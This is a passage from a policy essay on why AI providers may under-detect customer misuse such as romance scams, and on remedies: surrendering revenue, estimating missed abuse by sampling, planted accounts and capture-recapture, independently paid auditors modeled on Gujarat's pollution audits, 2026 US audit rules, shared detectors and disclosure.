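Sumit Agarwal and Itzhak Ben-David studied an American bank that moved some of its small-business loan officers from a salary to pay based partly on loan volume. The officers made more and larger loans, and more of the loans went bad. Removing volume pay would probably make checks stricter, though the study only tested adding it.

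Paying staff in shares is the harder problem at AI companies. Paying the head of a misuse team only in cash would remove this conflict of interest, but a company whose shares are rising quickly would struggle to hire anyone on those terms.

Any bonus that replaces a revenue-based one can also distort staff incentives. Paying for bans encourages wrongful bans, and paying for a low miss rate gives staff a reason to make the tests that measure it easier. A plain salary is safer, although an investigator who hopes for promotion into a product team may still be lenient with that team's customers.

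### Surrendering the revenue

The most direct remedy would make a company hand over what it earned from accounts it later banned. But the simple version of this rule strengthens the incentive to under-detect misuse, because the company pays only for the misuse it finds.

In the worked example, the extra detection stops $200 million of rule-breaking revenue. Suppose the customers behind it had already paid another $100 million before the company could catch them. The table compares two versions of the rule with the original example.

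| Effect of ten more points of detection ($ million) | No surrender | Surrender for detected accounts only | Surrender for missed accounts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own costs avoided | +40 | +40 | +40 |
| Profit lost on rule-breakers | −170 | −170 | −170 |
| Profit lost on honest customers | −27 | −27 | −27 |
| Cost of the work | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Effect on revenue surrendered | 0 | −100 | +200 |
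| Net | −177 | −277 | +23 |

If the rule covers only detected accounts, it penalizes detection, because the company gives up the $100 million only if it finds the misuse.

If outsiders also estimate the revenue from missed accounts and the company has to surrender it, the company owes the $100 million whether or not it looks for those accounts. It would also have to surrender the next $200 million from those customers, so stopping them now saves it that amount and makes looking harder slightly profitable.

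The outsiders' estimate has to be fairly complete, because in this example the company breaks even only if it pays for about 92% of the $300 million it would otherwise have missed. If outsiders can trace only a third of that money, the charge has to be nearly 2.8 times the revenue they trace.

Lawmakers could require less of outsiders by charging a lower rate on accounts the company finds itself, as in Arlen and Kraakman's two-level penalty. If the company kept all the revenue from those accounts, outsiders would need to charge it for only 59% of the revenue from accounts it missed. But the company would then earn more by catching customers slowly. Letting it keep revenue only from customers it catches within, say, 60 days might help.

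Money from banned customers should go to victims or the government's general budget. If it paid for the detection team or the outside testers, they would have a reason to want more bans, whether or not the customers deserved them.

Google's settlement over drug advertising came close to combining the surrender of revenue from misuse with outside tests of detection. In 2011 the company forfeited $500 million, which covered its revenue from Canadian pharmacies' ads for illegal sales to Americans and the pharmacies' own revenue from those sales. Investigators had set up undercover websites and advertised illegal drug sales through Google's system. According to the Justice Department, after Google learned of the investigation in 2009, it began to require certification from online pharmacies and hired an independent company to help find advertisers who got around its screening. Google made these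 improvements two years before the forfeiture, so the threat of being caught may have influenced it more than the payment did.

### Estimating what nobody found

Outsiders can't charge a company for the misuse it misses unless they can estimate how much it misses. They could start with below-threshold testing, which reviews a sample of activity that scored just too low to trigger an alert. U.S. Bancorp did this testing but stopped when it couldn't handle the results. Outsiders could then extend the testing to accounts with very low suspicion scores.

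A company might have 10 million accounts that raised no alert, 100,000 of which scored just under the alert threshold. Reviewers read 1,000 of those 100,000 accounts and find 50 abusers. They read another 1,000 from the remaining 9.9 million and find two. At those rates, the company has missed about 5,000 abusers near the threshold and 19,800 farther below it. A test of only the accounts near the threshold would have overlooked about four-fifths of the missed abusers.

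The larger number depends on two accounts, so from sampling error alone the true number could be anywhere from about 2,400 to 71,000. If reviewers also mistakenly judge one innocent account in 1,000 to be abusive, they add about 9,900 to the total. Two people should therefore judge each suspicious account separately.

Planted test accounts can measure misuse detection with little reading of customers' conversations. Testers open accounts, act out a scam with invented victims, and record how many accounts the provider catches and how long it takes. If the provider catches 60 of 100, its detection rate for that kind of scam is probably between 50% and 70%. The method works even for customers with zero data retention, because the testers know what they sent. It doesn't measure how many real abusers there are, and real abusers may be more inventive than the testers.

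Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman used a similar method on firms that set up companies for clients. Posing as would-be customers, they sent more than 7,000 emails to these firms around the world asking for anonymous shell companies. Nearly half of the replies didn't ask for the proof of identity that international standards require, a failure that a count of rejected customers couldn't have shown.

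A third method compares two detectors, much as biologists estimate the fish in a lake by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. Suppose one detector finds 400 abusive accounts, another finds 250, and 50 accounts are on both lists. The second detector found 50 of the first one's 400, or one in eight. If it finds one in eight of all abusers, its 250 imply a total of

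400 × 250 ÷ 50 = 2,000

Together the detectors found 600 accounts (400 + 250 − 50), or 30% of the estimated 2,000, and missed the other 1,400. Allowing for sampling error alone, the total could be between roughly 1,500 and 2,500.

The calculation assumes that an account found by one detector is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two classifiers trained on the same old cases will break that assumption, because both catch crude scams and miss clever ones. If they had 200 accounts in common, the estimate would be 400 × 250 ÷ 200 = 500. The 450 accounts they found would look like 90% of the misusing accounts even if the true total were still 2,000.

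Detectors that specialize in different kinds of misuse cause the opposite error. If one mostly finds malware and the other mostly finds fraud, their findings overlap very little and the estimated total is too high. A provider should therefore estimate each kind of misuse separately and compare sources that work differently, such as its own classifier and complaints from victims. It also has to link accounts to the people behind them, or a scammer with 500 accounts will distort the estimates.

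### Who pays the checker

A company that hires its own tester can choose one who finds little. The best evidence on how to prevent this comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new way to appoint and pay the auditors who check factories' pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. In an experiment described in J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, researchers working with the state regulator randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

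| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Random assignment |
| Who paid | The plant, at a negotiated price | A common pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Re-checks | None | Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning |
| Reward for accuracy | None | A bonus in the second year |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine matter in smoke, when 59% did. They placed nearly three-quarters of plants just under the limit, when only 19% were there. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

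Under the old system, 29% of reports falsely showed pollution within the limit. The new system cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people. The plants responded by reducing their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the reductions coming from the dirtiest plants.

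The experiment changed the appointment, the fee and the re-checks together, so it can't show how well each works alone. A law that adopted only central payment might achieve much less. The plants also had good reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off power or water to almost 10% of them in the year before the study. Honest audits may not change the behavior of a company that faces no penalty.

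Measuring smoke is also easier than judging prompts, because two engineers with the same instrument should get similar readings. J-PAL thinks adapted versions of the reform would produce similar results in other audit markets. It seems plausible that they would reduce the conflict of interest, but less certain that they would make audits more accurate.

In a version for AI companies, each company would pay into a pool in proportion to its usage, a public agency would assign it an auditor at random, and a second auditor would repeat a fifth of the work. In the formula, an audit raises ℓ, the company's own cost per dollar of missed misuse, because it makes discovery more likely. ℓ would reach the break-even level of about $1.08 only if the findings carried real penalties.

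### Audits at AI companies in 2026

A company can start with an internal audit team that checks whether its risk controls work and reports to the board, as Schuett (2023) proposes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The auditors would examine the misuse team's work without running it. Schuett also notes that internal audit slows things down, can be captured by senior managers, and depends on auditors who can recognize ineffective practices.

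*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) applies internal auditing to several layers of a company. The layer relevant to misuse covers the systems around a model, including usage monitoring and protection against API abuse. Auditors would check these controls in live operation, including whether the logs record the relevant exchanges. Gomez and colleagues expect such audits to stay current longer than tests of the models themselves, because logging and access controls change less often.

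Internal auditors know the product and can see confidential data without sending it outside the company, but they still work for it. They could run below-threshold tests every quarter, and an outsider could repeat part of each test, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, set out a fuller plan for outside auditors, who would verify what companies claim about deliberate misuse as well as other risks. They define four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, the next relies less on the company's word, and the top two aren't yet feasible. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend:

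- disclosure of all financial ties
- standard contract terms, so that a company can't shop around for a friendly auditor
- a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies
- an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that oversees American accounting firms

Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on alternatives to having audited companies pay their auditors. The rules American officials have adopted so far mostly do not settle who should pay.

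The nearest deadlines come from the White House. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment to independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. On December 3 the White House published dates for it. Each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an external auditor by the end of December, and should aim to convene an independent board committee by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon, which holds the retained conversations of Claude customers on Bedrock, is not one of the six companies.

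| Place | What it has adopted | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House and six companies | Each company hires an external auditor | Voluntary, due by December 31 |
| Illinois | Yearly independent audit for large developers | Law signed; audits begin in January 2028 |
| California | Standards for verification organizations and a register of AI auditors | Laws signed; the state still has to build the system |
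| Virginia | A study of how to license auditors | Recommendations expected before any licensing law |

Among these, only Illinois requires audits. Its law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic took in $3 million every half hour or slightly longer, on average, in the first nine months of 2026. Developers also hire their own auditors, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system.

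California's governor signed two laws on third-party AI auditing in September 2026, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported. One asks a state agency to help set standards for verification organizations. The other creates a register of AI auditors, and only those on it may offer AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. A version of the register bill that CalMatters published before the signing would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company in which they have a financial interest. The audit fee presumably doesn't count as a financial interest, since that would disqualify every paid auditor.

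A draft in Congress by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan would go further, requiring audits twice a year by state-licensed organizations and giving the auditors some protection from lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has also endorsed mandatory outside safety reviews.

These measures focus on model safety and catastrophic risk. An auditor could find a company fully compliant with Illinois law without ever asking how many romance scams it missed. Lawmakers could fix this fairly cheaply by adding an estimate of missed misuse to an audit companies must already undergo.

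### A detector that serves several companies

Companies could instead hand part of the detection to a body that sells nothing and so earns no margin on scammers. If its rules required it to count harm to victims in full, this body would choose the ten extra points of detection that a profit-seeking company rejects.

A monitor shared by several AI providers could also spot abusers who spread a job across them. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority does something comparable for American stock trading. Brokers fund it through fees, and it monitors trading across exchanges, so it can spot a trader who splits a manipulation between two of them.

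A body that gets the blame for every missed crime but loses nothing when it flags an honest customer may flag far too many honest customers. Someone has to represent them, for instance through an appeals panel that can restore accounts quickly.

Privacy is the larger obstacle. Five Dutch banks set up a joint company in 2020 to look for money laundering patterns across their combined payments. The Dutch privacy regulator warned of mass surveillance, and the banks later wound the project down because new EU rules restricted that kind of data pooling. A shared database of chatbot conversations would be more intrusive than one of payments, and a government-run database would raise the US constitutional problem with compelled searches.

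Companies can also share threat data, which changes their incentives less than a shared detector would. A provider that bans a scam ring can pass on the ring's email domains, payment details and methods without passing on any honest customer's conversations. This makes detection cheaper, because each company can start from what others have found, and makes bans harder to escape. Each company still decides what to do with the information.

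Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models, though the forum concentrates on the most serious dangers. Companies also exchange leads informally, as when a tip from WhatsApp led OpenAI to a Cambodian scam operation. But no provider is known to check new customers against lists of people banned by other providers. Such lists would need an appeals process, since one company's mistake could lead every provider to turn away an honest developer.

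### Publishing rule-breaking revenue every year

Anthropic disclosed its 5% to 7% estimate because it was about to sell shares. A rule could require every large provider to disclose the same figure each year. This disclosure would raise ℓ, since investors could discount the revenue and customers could avoid a company that depended on it. It would also cost the least of the separations listed, because the accounts already contain most of the information.

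Like a ban count, the figure covers only the misuse the company found, so a manager who expects a high number to bring bad headlines has one more reason to look less hard for misuse. The figure would be far more useful alongside an independent estimate of how much misuse the company missed.

Restaurant hygiene grades are a rough test of disclosure. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that after Los Angeles County made restaurants display their inspection grades, hygiene scores improved and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. In 2019, Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that an unusual salmonella outbreak before the change explained the apparent fall in illness. Even if the original finding is right, it applies to grades assigned by public inspectors, whereas an AI provider would be grading itself.

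### The costs of separation

Sampling invades privacy even when the reviewers are careful. In the example above, they read 2,000 accounts to find 52 abusers, so strangers read the conversations of 1,948 customers who had done nothing wrong. A provider can reduce this intrusion by removing names, having a model read the conversations first, and relying on planted accounts where possible. Customers who hold their own monitoring data, as under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would have to give the auditor access to it.

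Outside control can also slow the response. The Chinese dating apps sent roughly 170,000 messages a day, so if Anthropic had needed an outside body's approval for a ban, more victims would have lost money each day it waited. The provider should keep the power to act immediately, and outsiders should review its decisions afterwards, including decisions not to act.

People outside the company know less about the product. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very hard. These problems affect planted accounts less than most tests, because understanding the crime matters more for the tester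 than understanding the model.

The cost of audits would fall hardest on small firms. A $2 million audit is trivial for Anthropic but takes a tenth of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 million. According to a California Legislature analysis of an earlier version of the register bill, business groups complained that the state was imposing audits before standards and qualified auditors existed. A revenue threshold like Illinois's spares small firms, but it also exempts many companies that build products on larger developers' models and may depend heavily on a few customers who misuse them. Checking these companies with a handful of planted accounts a year would cost less than a full audit.

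Abusers may also leave for open models, which anyone can download and run at home, where no provider's detection team can see what they do. This has already happened with sexual deepfakes. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared ten families of open video models by their search hits on Civitai, a model-sharing site, and an archive of it. One family, Wan 2.x, accounted for 62% of hits for models specialized in sexual content and 41% of hits for other models.

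Yet the same study includes evidence that controls can work. In 2022, OpenAI offered its image generator DALL-E 2 only through its own service, using an API with filters and account suspensions. Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of it to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download a few months later with a filter that was easy to switch off, became a standard tool for making them. The models also differed in their training data, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment. But it suggests that a provider's controls can prevent much of the abuse on its own service, and that the harm moves elsewhere only to the extent that a good open substitute exists.

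Strict detection at one provider prevents less misuse when abusers can switch to an equally good model. A romance scam needs fluent, friendly messages, which an open model can already write, so strict detection may mostly inconvenience the scammers. An attack on a well-defended network may need the strongest model available, and the strongest models are still closed. Regulators who can afford to test for only a few kinds of misuse would get more for their money by choosing those for which abusers have no equally good alternative.
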